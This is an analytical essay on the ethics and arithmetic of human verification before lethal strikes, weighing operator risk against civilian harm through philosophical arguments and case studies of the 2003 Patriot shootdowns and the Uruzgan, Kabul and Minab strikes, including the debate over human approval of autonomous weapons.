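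Luban illustrates this with a story from the First World War that Walzer had used. Frank Richards, a soldier in France, had orders to throw grenades into cellars where Germans might be hiding. He shouted a warning first, in case the people below were French. Luban supposes that a shout saves any civilians, and that without one they are all killed or injured. If the people are Germans, shouting gives Richards a 50% chance of injury, against none if he keeps quiet. The ratio of civilian risk to soldier risk looks like 2 to 1. But if Germans are in only one in ten of the occupied cellars, Richards's added risk per cellar is 5%, and Luban puts the ratio at 20 to 1.

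Strictly, the ratio is 18 to 1 for one civilian per cellar, because only nine cellars in ten hold civilians to save. The correction matters more if nine cellars in ten hold Germans instead. Shouting then adds a 45% risk for Richards and saves a civilian only one time in ten, so the ratio falls to about 0.22 to 1. The case for shouting can therefore be very strong in one village and weak in the next. Shouting is also a form of verification that takes little effort, since any answer helps to show who is there.

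Luban concludes that a ratio above one is wrong because it treats a soldier's life as worth more than a civilian's. He goes further for soldiers, arguing that they should accept ratios below one, perhaps far below. One reason is that their own violence creates the danger. Similarly, someone transporting dangerous chemicals must not run from an accident and leave bystanders to deal with it, even if the accident was nobody's fault. The other is professional honour, as with firefighters. He asked a few US Army officers who taught ethics at West Point, and one wrote that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable" than a civilian's. Luban admits the sample is small and unrepresentative.

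He also sets a ceiling on the risk itself. A 50% chance of death or injury might be too much to ask of Richards whatever the ratio, while 5% might not be. The break-even formula has no such ceiling, so with enough bystanders it would justify sending an operator to near-certain death. Anyone who uses it needs a separate limit on the risk one person may be ordered to face.

Luban's factual claim, that the ratio is almost certainly above one in city fighting, is less well supported. He reasons that trained soldiers with armour and medical support add little to their own danger by going closer. Kasher and Yadlin list dangers that soldiers face and nearby civilians mostly don't, including mines, abduction and deliberate enemy fire. Walzer responds that recent wars have killed and injured far more civilians than soldiers. Neither the list nor the totals settle the question, because the ratio depends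 on how much each group's danger changes when soldiers move closer.

A commander might claim that a trained soldier is worth more because the soldier will save others later. One could say the same of an operator who will catch future mistakes. Luban replies that the dead civilian may have been a surgeon, and that nobody can honestly make these calculations. He adds that treating soldiers as assets can also justify the opposite conclusion, since an army may sacrifice an asset if the mission requires it. He also rejects giving soldiers extra weight because voters dislike casualties, since an army would then be allowed to kill more foreign civilians if its public were less willing to accept losses.

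### When an operator is owed distance

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, also considered how much risk soldiers should bear, and argued that armies have a duty to use drones. He based this on a principle of unnecessary risk, which he proposed in 2010. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also be just and must not make the world worse. By this principle, sending a crew wrongs them if a remotely flown aircraft can do the mission as well.

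The principle is hard to reject, but the conclusion about drones depends entirely on whether a remote operator can do the job "as well as" a soldier on the scene. An analyst on another continent can destroy the white van perfectly well. But if the goal is to destroy it only if it holds explosives, an operator who catches 60% of wrong proposals from a distance does the job worse than one who catches 80% from the roadside. The risk to the soldier at the roadside is then no longer unnecessary in Strawser's sense.

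The commander is not necessarily required to send the soldier. Strawser's principle rules out pointless danger, but it doesn't say how much danger is justified when it serves a purpose. That depends on how much sending the soldier would improve the outcome, how many lives are at stake and how much each counts, which brings back the dispute between Kasher and Yadlin and their critics. If better equipment or more time lets the remote operator do as well as the soldier, the commander again has a duty to keep the soldier away.

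Luban assumes that distant attacks are less discriminating than close ones, and dismisses as science fiction any drone good enough to reverse this. That simplification was reasonable for artillery fired at a block of flats, but it is less reliable for a drone that can watch a door for six hours, at least when what matters is visible from the air. When the remote operator can verify the target better, Strawser and Luban would both choose the drone.

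Strawser's principle also gives no special value to having a person check. If a machine could do the job equally well alone, protecting the operator would be a reason to remove the operator. Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings* on the condition that they redistribute risk fairly. That is a better test than the operator's safety alone, because it also counts the risk to people under the drone.

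### Killing without being at risk

The legal scholar Paul Kahn raises a different objection, which he calls the paradox of riskless warfare. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong personally, many of them conscripts. Kahn traces that permission to the danger each side poses to the other, which makes the killing a kind of mutual self-defence. If one side can kill without danger to itself, the justification weakens and war starts to resemble policing. Police need grounds for using force against a particular person, and the uniform that person wears is not enough.

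Kahn's complaint is about what permits the killing in the first place. One answer is that soldiers also defend other people, so a rocket crew aiming at a town is a legitimate target even if it could never hit the drone operator. This is a better answer than the common reply that war was never a fair match. Strawser, as quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), sees drones as part of "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", and archers and artillery crews also tried to kill people who couldn't reach them. That history answers the complaint that drones are unsporting, but not Kahn's.

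That answer does not rebut all of Kahn's argument. A soldier under fire who misidentifies someone can plead that there was no time to make sure. An operator in no danger cannot, unless the target is about to harm someone else. So an army that protects its operators should hold them to a stricter standard of identification, closer to the one for police. Kasher and Yadlin give an example of the exception, in which terrorists in a Gaza building are about to fire a missile at the Israeli town of Sderot. They suppose that the missile could kill some 20 residents and that soldiers sent to look would probably arrive too late, so being safe does not give the operator more time to make sure.

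### Unequal weights in the break-even example

In the example of 1,000 proposed actions, the break-even risk was 1% per action, or 0.81% if a nervous operator makes 19 extra false vetoes. Both figures give an operator's life the same weight as a bystander's. Luban's ban on ratios above one is equivalent to this equal weighting, while requiring soldiers to accept ratios as low as one half is equivalent to giving a civilian's life twice the weight of a soldier's.

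Kasher and Yadlin need a third weight, for the state's own civilians, because a needless refusal may harm them, as it would in Sderot. They rank the three groups but give no numbers. For illustration, suppose that one of the state's own civilians counts twice as much as an operator, and an operator twice as much as a foreign civilian. In the table, wrong actions harm foreign civilians and needless refusals harm the state's own. Before weighting, a needless refusal does a tenth as much harm as a wrong action.

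| How lives count | Break-even added risk if false vetoes stay the same | Break-even added risk with 19 more false vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 1% | 0.81% |
| An operator counts double any civilian | 0.5% | 0.41% |
| Any civilian counts double an operator | 2% | 1.62% |
| Own civilian counts double an operator, who counts double a foreign civilian | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| No benefit to foreign civilians can justify added risk to an operator | 0 | 0 |

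Doubling the weight given to one life relative to another changes the answer by only a factor of two, whereas cutting the error rate tenfold cuts the basic figure tenfold. People who disagree moderately about the value of a soldier's life may therefore have less to argue about than they think, and more to gain from measuring error rates. The last row, which is how Walzer reads Kasher and Yadlin's official position, is an exception because under that ranking no measurement could justify sending anyone closer for the sake of foreign civilians.

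The break-even risk depends heavily on who is harmed by hesitation. In the fourth row, the extra false vetoes cut it from 0.5% to 0.12%, because each one now harms people whom the state ranks highest.

Kasher and Yadlin complain that Walzer's rule of "some risk" is too vague to give soldiers, since every commander would read it differently. Walzer answers that philosophers in their offices should not try to set a figure, and that officers have to judge whether a risk is within an acceptable range. An army that recorded its operators' mistakes could at least make those judgements more consistent.

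### Operators with an employer

The problem seems easier when soldiers are volunteers, because they have consented to serve. A letter to The New York Review of Books treated death and injury as an occupational risk for professional soldiers but not for conscripts. Kasher and Yadlin deny that volunteering settles much. They argue that a state may not use volunteers however it likes, just as it may not allow slavery because somebody volunteers for it. *Filling the Ranks*, on military recruitment, rejects the argument that the overall benefits of a military career justify exposing young recruits to risk.

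Safety drivers, robot technicians and deminers can usually resign more easily than soldiers, but their consent still depends on knowing the danger and having another way to earn a living. Extra pay may compensate them for the danger without making them better at spotting a wrong action. It can even lead an employer to keep paying people to take risks that a better sensor would make unnecessary. Training is more useful because it can both improve the check and make the operator safer.

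Luban's argument about who creates the danger also works differently in a company. A soldier who stays at a distance shifts the danger of the soldier's own attack onto civilians. But the company, not the technician who checks a robot, decided to install it, and the company can often spend money to reduce the danger to both the technician and the public. It should ask whether it could pay to remove a risk before asking which of the two should bear it.

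British law makes that a duty. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and they owe a similar duty to other people their work may endanger. The courts interpret the phrase using *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported section of a roadway collapsed. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employee's agreement to take the job does not release the employer from the duty.

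This is stricter than the break-even test, in which a precaution is worth taking only if it does more good than harm. It also sets how much an employer must spend before it can call a danger necessary, which Strawser's principle leaves out. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has suggested an upper limit of about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. For an operator who makes 1,000 checks a year, the workers' limit allows about a one-in-a-million chance of death per check, and the employer would still have to reduce that further where practicable. At a 1% chance of death per check, a single check would carry ten times the yearly limit. A factory can stop the machine until someone finds a safer way to check it, an option that a soldier under fire rarely has.

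## Verifying under attack: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An air-defence crew may have to check a target that is flying at them, and if the threat is real, every second of checking adds to their danger. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot used fixed rules written by engineers, not machine learning, so these were not AI decisions in the modern sense. But its software identified the targets and the crews had very little time to overrule it, as they would with an AI system in the same role.

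### What a Patriot crew could see and stop

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where the crew sees radar tracks as symbols on a screen. The computer sorts each track into a class, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmissions, including the battery's own). It uses the object's flight path and other features, including whether the object answers an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft should reply with a code. If no reply comes, the aircraft may be hostile or its transponder may be broken.

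John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if a person authorizes it, which puts the operator in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, so the operator is on the loop. In both modes, the crew can abort an interceptor in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is full of friendly aircraft and mistakes are much more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but attitudes changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot faced ballistic missiles that moved too fast for step-by-step human control. Hawley mainly criticizes automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with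 few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

The crew therefore faced the danger of operating at close range without the extra information that being close usually provides. Everything they knew about a target came through a screen or a radio, and someone farther back with better links could have known more.

### The British Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

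The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and was so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met it. The British inquiry thought the definition should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

Two kinds of IFF code might have corrected the mistake. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes might not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

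The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The investigators thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. At Djakovica, too, people who were farther away but knew more about the general situation raised the useful doubt.

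Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. But if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence. That seems fair to the crew, though it leaves open whether they should have been given those rules.

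### The US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

About two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Robert Riggs, a reporter with the battery, thought Iraqi mortars had hit it. In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he also describes operators who saw incoming missiles on their screens and wondered whether they were real. The Register (2004) quotes him recalling that a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in and shouted at the crew not to shoot.

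After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. Hawley explains that they left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces the interference to several Patriot radars that were close together and tracking the same aircraft.

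The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile with its own seeker and homed in on an F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, near Karbala in central Iraq. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

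The standby rule was supposed to make the system wait for a human decision, but one action both prepared the launcher and approved the shot. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight. To abort it, the officer would have had to realize within seconds that his order had launched a missile. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings. White's father said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

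### Why crews trusted the symbol

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths. A Central Command spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Iraq fired six others, which Patriot crews did not engage because of where they would land.

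Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, a very low rate. But Patriot fired at only eleven targets, nine missiles and the two aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were wrong. A crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know the 18% figure, because it is closer to the chance that the symbol is false. It is also a rough stand-in for *p* in the break-even formula, the share of proposed actions that are wrong, though nobody published how many false targets crews had refused to engage.

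The Board concluded that designers had built a largely automatic procedure for heavy missile attacks, and that it poorly suited a war with few missiles and crowded skies. It recommended that the Pentagon give operators more control, repair Mode 4, which had already performed badly in exercises, and set up safe return corridors for aircraft.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first. In signal detection terms, the new rule made crews hold fire more often without helping them tell a missile from a Tornado. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done.

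In 1992, Hawley warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. Still, after the Gulf War, the Army reduced its crews' experience and their training, which consisted largely of rote drills. A general later asked him how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley mainly recommended building expertise by having crews practise difficult cases until they know when to trust the system, because an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

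The Army has since added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to query the computer about how it classified a track. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

Ding is more doubtful that better crews would have helped, because they had so little time and information for overruling the computer. He blames a development process that let operators comment only once the design could no longer be changed. Both explanations are probably right. Training can teach a crew to doubt a symbol, but the crew then needs a second source to check, such as another radar or a headquarters that knows which flights are due home.

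### Two ships, two opposite errors

Two earlier disasters in the Persian Gulf show what can happen when a crew waits too long or fires too soon. People made the decisions in both, without AI. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The crew had been tracking the jet but did not fire before the missiles struck, and 37 sailors died. The attack gave other captains in the Gulf a reason to fire sooner.

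On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its radar operators mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Ding blames the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience on similar ships, had argued in the 1970s for displaying the rate of change, but lost the argument. The computer may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned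 its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft.

The Vincennes crew had correct data and about four times as long to decide as the Patriot crew, but still made the wrong decision. More time helps only if operators can find and read the evidence that would change their minds. A rule to hold fire in doubtful cases would have protected the airliner, but it might have led to deaths on the Stark.

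### How many seconds are left for checking

A simple time budget shows how much checking is possible. Let *D* be the distance the target travels from detection to the last point where an interceptor can usefully hit it, and *v* its closing speed. Subtract the interceptor's flight time, *f*, and the system's processing time, *s*:

time for checking = *D* / *v* − *f* − *s*

The speeds and distances below are illustrative and don't describe any real system. Every row assumes five seconds of processing. The last column assumes that a sensor 40 kilometres farther forward detects the target 40 kilometres farther out and passes on the track at once.

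| Target and closing speed | *D* | Time to cover *D* | Interceptor flight | Time for checking | Added by forward sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, 1,500 m/s | 60 km | 40 s | 10 s | 25 s | 27 s |
| Anti-radiation missile, 800 m/s | 60 km | 75 s | 10 s | 60 s | 50 s |
| Low-flying cruise missile, 250 m/s | 25 km | 100 s | 10 s | 85 s | 160 s |
| Propeller-driven attack drone, 50 m/s | 10 km | 200 s | 60 s | 135 s | 800 s |

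Earlier warning helps most against slow targets. The forward sensor adds more than 13 minutes to the time available for the drone. It roughly doubles the time available for the ballistic missile, but that is still too short for a check that takes a full minute. The sensor can also improve the check itself if it sees the target from another angle or with different equipment. A crewed sensor puts its crew closer to the enemy, so an uncrewed one is better.

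A crew that can abort an interceptor in flight can also gain time by launching first and continuing to check until shortly before impact. This recovers up to ten seconds in the first three rows, but aborting wastes the interceptor. Against a suspected anti-radiation missile, the crew may also be able to switch off the radar that attracts it, though they would then lose sight of everything else.

Designers could also reduce the operators' exposure. Patriot operators work from a screen, so the control station could be several kilometres from the radar and launchers, connected by cable. The operators would lose no information and would be safer from a missile aimed at the radar. They would still have to hurry to protect the troops or town behind the battery, but they would have less reason to hurry for their own safety.

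### Defensive exemptions and the five-second rule

US policy makes special allowance for autonomous weapons used in defence. The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief notes that the directive permits such weapons under human supervision for time-critical defence, especially to protect installations, vehicles and ships from attacks by many weapons at once. The directive also exempts these systems from the senior-level review it requires for many other autonomous weapons.

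*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions and says that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI argues that people understand almost nothing about a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little after about seven. It cites, among other evidence, a laboratory study of how quickly drivers in automated cars understand the traffic around them. That is weak evidence for air defence, where a symbol on a screen shows much less than a view of the road.

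The Patriot cases do not support the figure either. ARI says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but its source, Hawley, gives no such number. The British inquiry says the crew had about one minute, twelve times the proposed minimum, and they still fired at a friendly aircraft. Patriot would presumably also qualify for the defensive exemption.

ARI calls the five seconds a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it. The proposal may be most valuable for making human approval the default and requiring a commander to justify each exception. The law would have to require approval explicitly, because otherwise a weapon could wait five seconds and fire without it. ARI also wants developers to document where they have tested a system and how it fails before the military buys it. That would address the Patriot's problems more directly, since exercises had already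 exposed the IFF failures and the missile definition did not fit Iraq.

### Does approving every intercept cost more lives than it saves?

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is a drone designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, requiring approval can cause more civilian and military casualties than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. It gives no data, but the claim is plausible enough to test with arithmetic.

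In Iraq in 2003, the two wrong engagements killed three people, so a check that stopped half of such mistakes would have saved 1.5 lives on average. If the check had also let through one of the nine real missiles, it would have led to more deaths than it prevented if that missile killed two or more people. In 1991, one Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a software timing error kept a Patriot from intercepting it. The Cipher Brief's claim could easily be true of ballistic missiles, if approval delays the shot too long. But with nine missiles in 30 days, a prepared crew might have checked each one without letting any through.

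Whether human approval of drone intercepts saves lives overall depends on who else is in the air. Where commanders have kept out all crewed aircraft, a wrong intercept usually destroys only a friendly drone, so approval saves almost no lives and even a small delay can make it harmful. Approval can save many more lives where airliners are also flying. If one intercept in 10,000 would hit an airliner with 290 people aboard, and an operator catches half of these mistakes, approval would save an average of 14.5 lives per 1,000 intercepts. If each drone that gets through kills 0.2 people on average, approval would be worthwhile until it lets through more than about 72 drones in 1,000.

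Speed is also less of an obstacle than "fractions of a second" suggests. An interceptor may have to steer that quickly just before impact, but a person can approve its target a minute or two earlier. The time budget allows 135 seconds to check one drone. If 30 arrive together and each check takes ten seconds, one operator can check only 13 in that time, but three operators can check them all. With the forward sensor, one operator has time to check more than 90. Operators can work far from the target area, as long as the enemy does not jam their link.

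Operators cannot check every target this way in a large salvo of ballistic missiles. If each check takes 25 seconds, one operator has time for two, so a salvo of 20 would need ten operators who never hesitated or picked the same target. Hawley criticizes automatic mode but accepts that such attacks require it.

Commanders can do part of the check before an attack by confirming that no crewed aircraft should be in a defined area, then allowing automatic fire only there and for a limited time. Elsewhere, a person would approve each target. An aircraft that strays into the area with a dead transponder would still be in danger, so the operators supervising the area need a second way to identify aircraft and a reliable way to call off an interceptor after launch.

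## Verifying from safety: the strikes on Uruzgan, Kabul and Minab

Operators who are out of danger ought to check targets better than a Patriot crew, because they have more time and nothing to fear personally. Their checks can still fail, as they did in American strikes that killed civilians in a convoy in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in 2010, a car in Kabul in 2021 and a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026. People identified the target at Uruzgan without AI, and no official inquiry has found that AI chose the car in Kabul. At Minab, an AI-enabled system helped to assemble the target list, but how much it contributed to the mistake is disputed. These three cases cannot show how often remote operators fail, because the strikes that operators rightly refuse rarely make the news.

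### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn, a US special forces team and Afghan soldiers landed by helicopter near a village in Uruzgan. A few miles away, more than two dozen people in three vehicles were travelling together for safety. Intercepted radio traffic suggested Taliban fighters were gathering to attack the team, and the vehicles appeared to be carrying them. A Predator drone followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Its crew worked in Nevada, while intelligence analysts known as screeners watched the same video in Florida and sent their observations by text message.

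*Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy* (2011), by the journalist David Cloud, reconstructs the crew's conversation from official transcripts. When the screeners reported a possible child, the crew were openly sceptical. A crew member took the travellers' stop to pray at dawn as a sign that they were Taliban, though many Afghan villagers pray at that hour. The crew later reported 21 men of fighting age, no women and two possible children. In radio exchanges with the soldiers on the ground, the possible children were then described as adolescents.

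The team's commander, an Army captain, could not see the vehicles himself. He believed they were manoeuvring to attack and approved a strike, although by then they were driving away from his team. Helicopters fired missiles and rockets, and stopped when aircrews noticed bright clothing and people who looked like women. The attack killed as many as 23 civilians, according to the Army's investigation under Major General Timothy McHale. McHale blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew, and command posts that failed to give the captain the evidence that the vehicles were no threat.

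The drone's video was poor evidence of people's ages or what they were carrying, and someone beside the road could probably have seen at once that there were women and children in the vehicles. But the screeners did suspect from the video that children were present, so part of the failure came later, when their warning was weakened as it was passed to the captain.

The crew were safe in Nevada, but they were talking to soldiers who expected an attack, and fear for someone else can also make an operator readier to approve a strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a decision not to strike from the same year. Houston Cantwell, now a retired general, was flying an F-16 to escort an Army convoy when the convoy came under fire from four directions as it entered an Afghan town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings that the fire came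 from. Through night-vision goggles he saw that no vehicles were exploding, and he judged that the fire was doing little harm. He and his wingman held off because their bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and took out the firing positions.

Cantwell checked how much danger the soldiers were in as well as who was shooting at them. At Uruzgan, the convoy's direction was evidence of how much danger the soldiers there were in, and the drone had been tracking the convoy all morning.

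### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, American forces at Kabul airport expected a second bombing. Three days earlier, an Islamic State bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans there. Intelligence pointed to a white Toyota Corolla. The strike cell, the team directing the drones, followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. He handled a computer bag and loaded containers of water into the car, and the strike cell mistook his errands for a bomber's preparations. A drone fired a missile at the car as he arrived home, killing him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

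Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented his findings that November. He concluded that the strike broke no law and attributed it to mistakes in execution, combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as supporting existing beliefs. The video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought an observer could easily have missed the child at the time. As Just Security notes, the military kept the full report classified.

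Eight hours of remote observation helps only if the observer sees things that a bomber would do more often, or less often, than an aid worker. Driving across the city and loading containers fit either. An observer who treats such actions as signs of a bomber can become more certain the longer they watch, without learning anything. Suppose the observer starts by giving the driver a 1 in 50 chance of being a bomber, then sees 20 such actions. None of them should change the estimate, but if the observer treats each one as 1.3 times as likely to come from a bomber, the estimate rises to 22% after ten actions and 80% after 20.

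A better use of the time is to look for a fact that would distinguish the two explanations, such as who owns the office where the car stopped.

Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, which could include appointing someone to argue against the strike. He also recommended that the strike cell and its supporting units share information better, and that the military review how crews check for civilians before firing. A sceptic could have helped in Kabul even without new information, because someone assigned to explain the driver's day as an aid worker's would have noticed how well each action fitted that explanation.

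A Just Security essay suggests that algorithms reviewing drone video may have matched the loading of the jugs to the pattern of a car bomb, and so proposed the target. This is speculation, as the essay says it is impossible to know how the target was selected, and the bias that Said described can occur without an algorithm.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

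The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images showed a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016, and brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings in 2018. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes to the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military seven years later. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took its coordinates from this outdated intelligence.

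Recent commercial satellite images would have shown the mistake at Minab, so nobody needed to go near the site to find it. As with NATO's cruise missile strikes in the Kosovo war, the attackers could not blame the poor check on danger to an aircrew.

SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting systems marked some records as out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes on those targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". CNN also reported that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first, as Aydogan (2026) recounts in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Updating mobile sites first makes sense because a missile launcher may have moved since yesterday. But a fixed site is easy to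 photograph again and will still be there tomorrow, so commanders could have left it off the first day's list if analysts had no time to update its record.

The planners hurried because they wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose comparing a target's record with a recent image takes ten minutes. That figure is invented, and a full review takes far longer. Checking 1,000 targets would then take about 167 hours, which ten people working eight-hour days could finish in just over two days. If the check had caught only the Minab school, it would have taken little more than an hour of work for each life saved.

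Central Command had a team for checks of this kind, set up in the reforms after the Kabul strike. Before the war, the Pentagon cut it from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that no one on the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

On 17 September 2026, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the Minab strike and that it was a war crime. In the mission's view, US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead recklessly. The committee on Kosovo found no such recklessness at Djakovica, where the pilots did not have years of photographs to consult.

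Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that, according to the mission, US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it sufficiently. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry describe an old record of a military facility. The difference matters because a commander may leave within the hour, which would give the attacker a reason to hurry that a fixed target such as a naval base would not.

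The Pentagon's own report might resolve this, but the Pentagon had not released it by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release, at least to lawmakers.

### What part AI played at Minab

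Central Command prepared its targets with Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and includes AI tools. With it, staff could do work on target lists in several minutes that used to take hours. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

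The wrong label was years old when it entered Maven, and none of these accounts describes an AI model misidentifying a picture of a school as a barracks. The software may still have contributed by letting planners assemble a long list of targets very quickly and by making them think it had checked the list. The strike could have happened without Maven, since old records and hurried commanders are enough to explain it. But planners working by hand might not have had so many targets ready on the first day.

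CNN's account and the officials' account also suggest opposite errors. Commanders trusted the system too little if they overrode its warnings, and staff trusted it too much if they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Both errors may have happened, at different stages. A rule that keeps a target off the list until someone has updated its record would restrain the commanders, but it would not help with records that the system fails to flag. For those, staff need to know exactly which checks the software makes.

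A person familiar with the work said that after the strike Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it had already caught some anomalies. The feature would add information if it could search the 2019 analyst's notes, but if it only rechecked the faulty database, it would mostly repeat the same mistakes. The feature also gives staff more reason to make the assumption that failed them at Minab.

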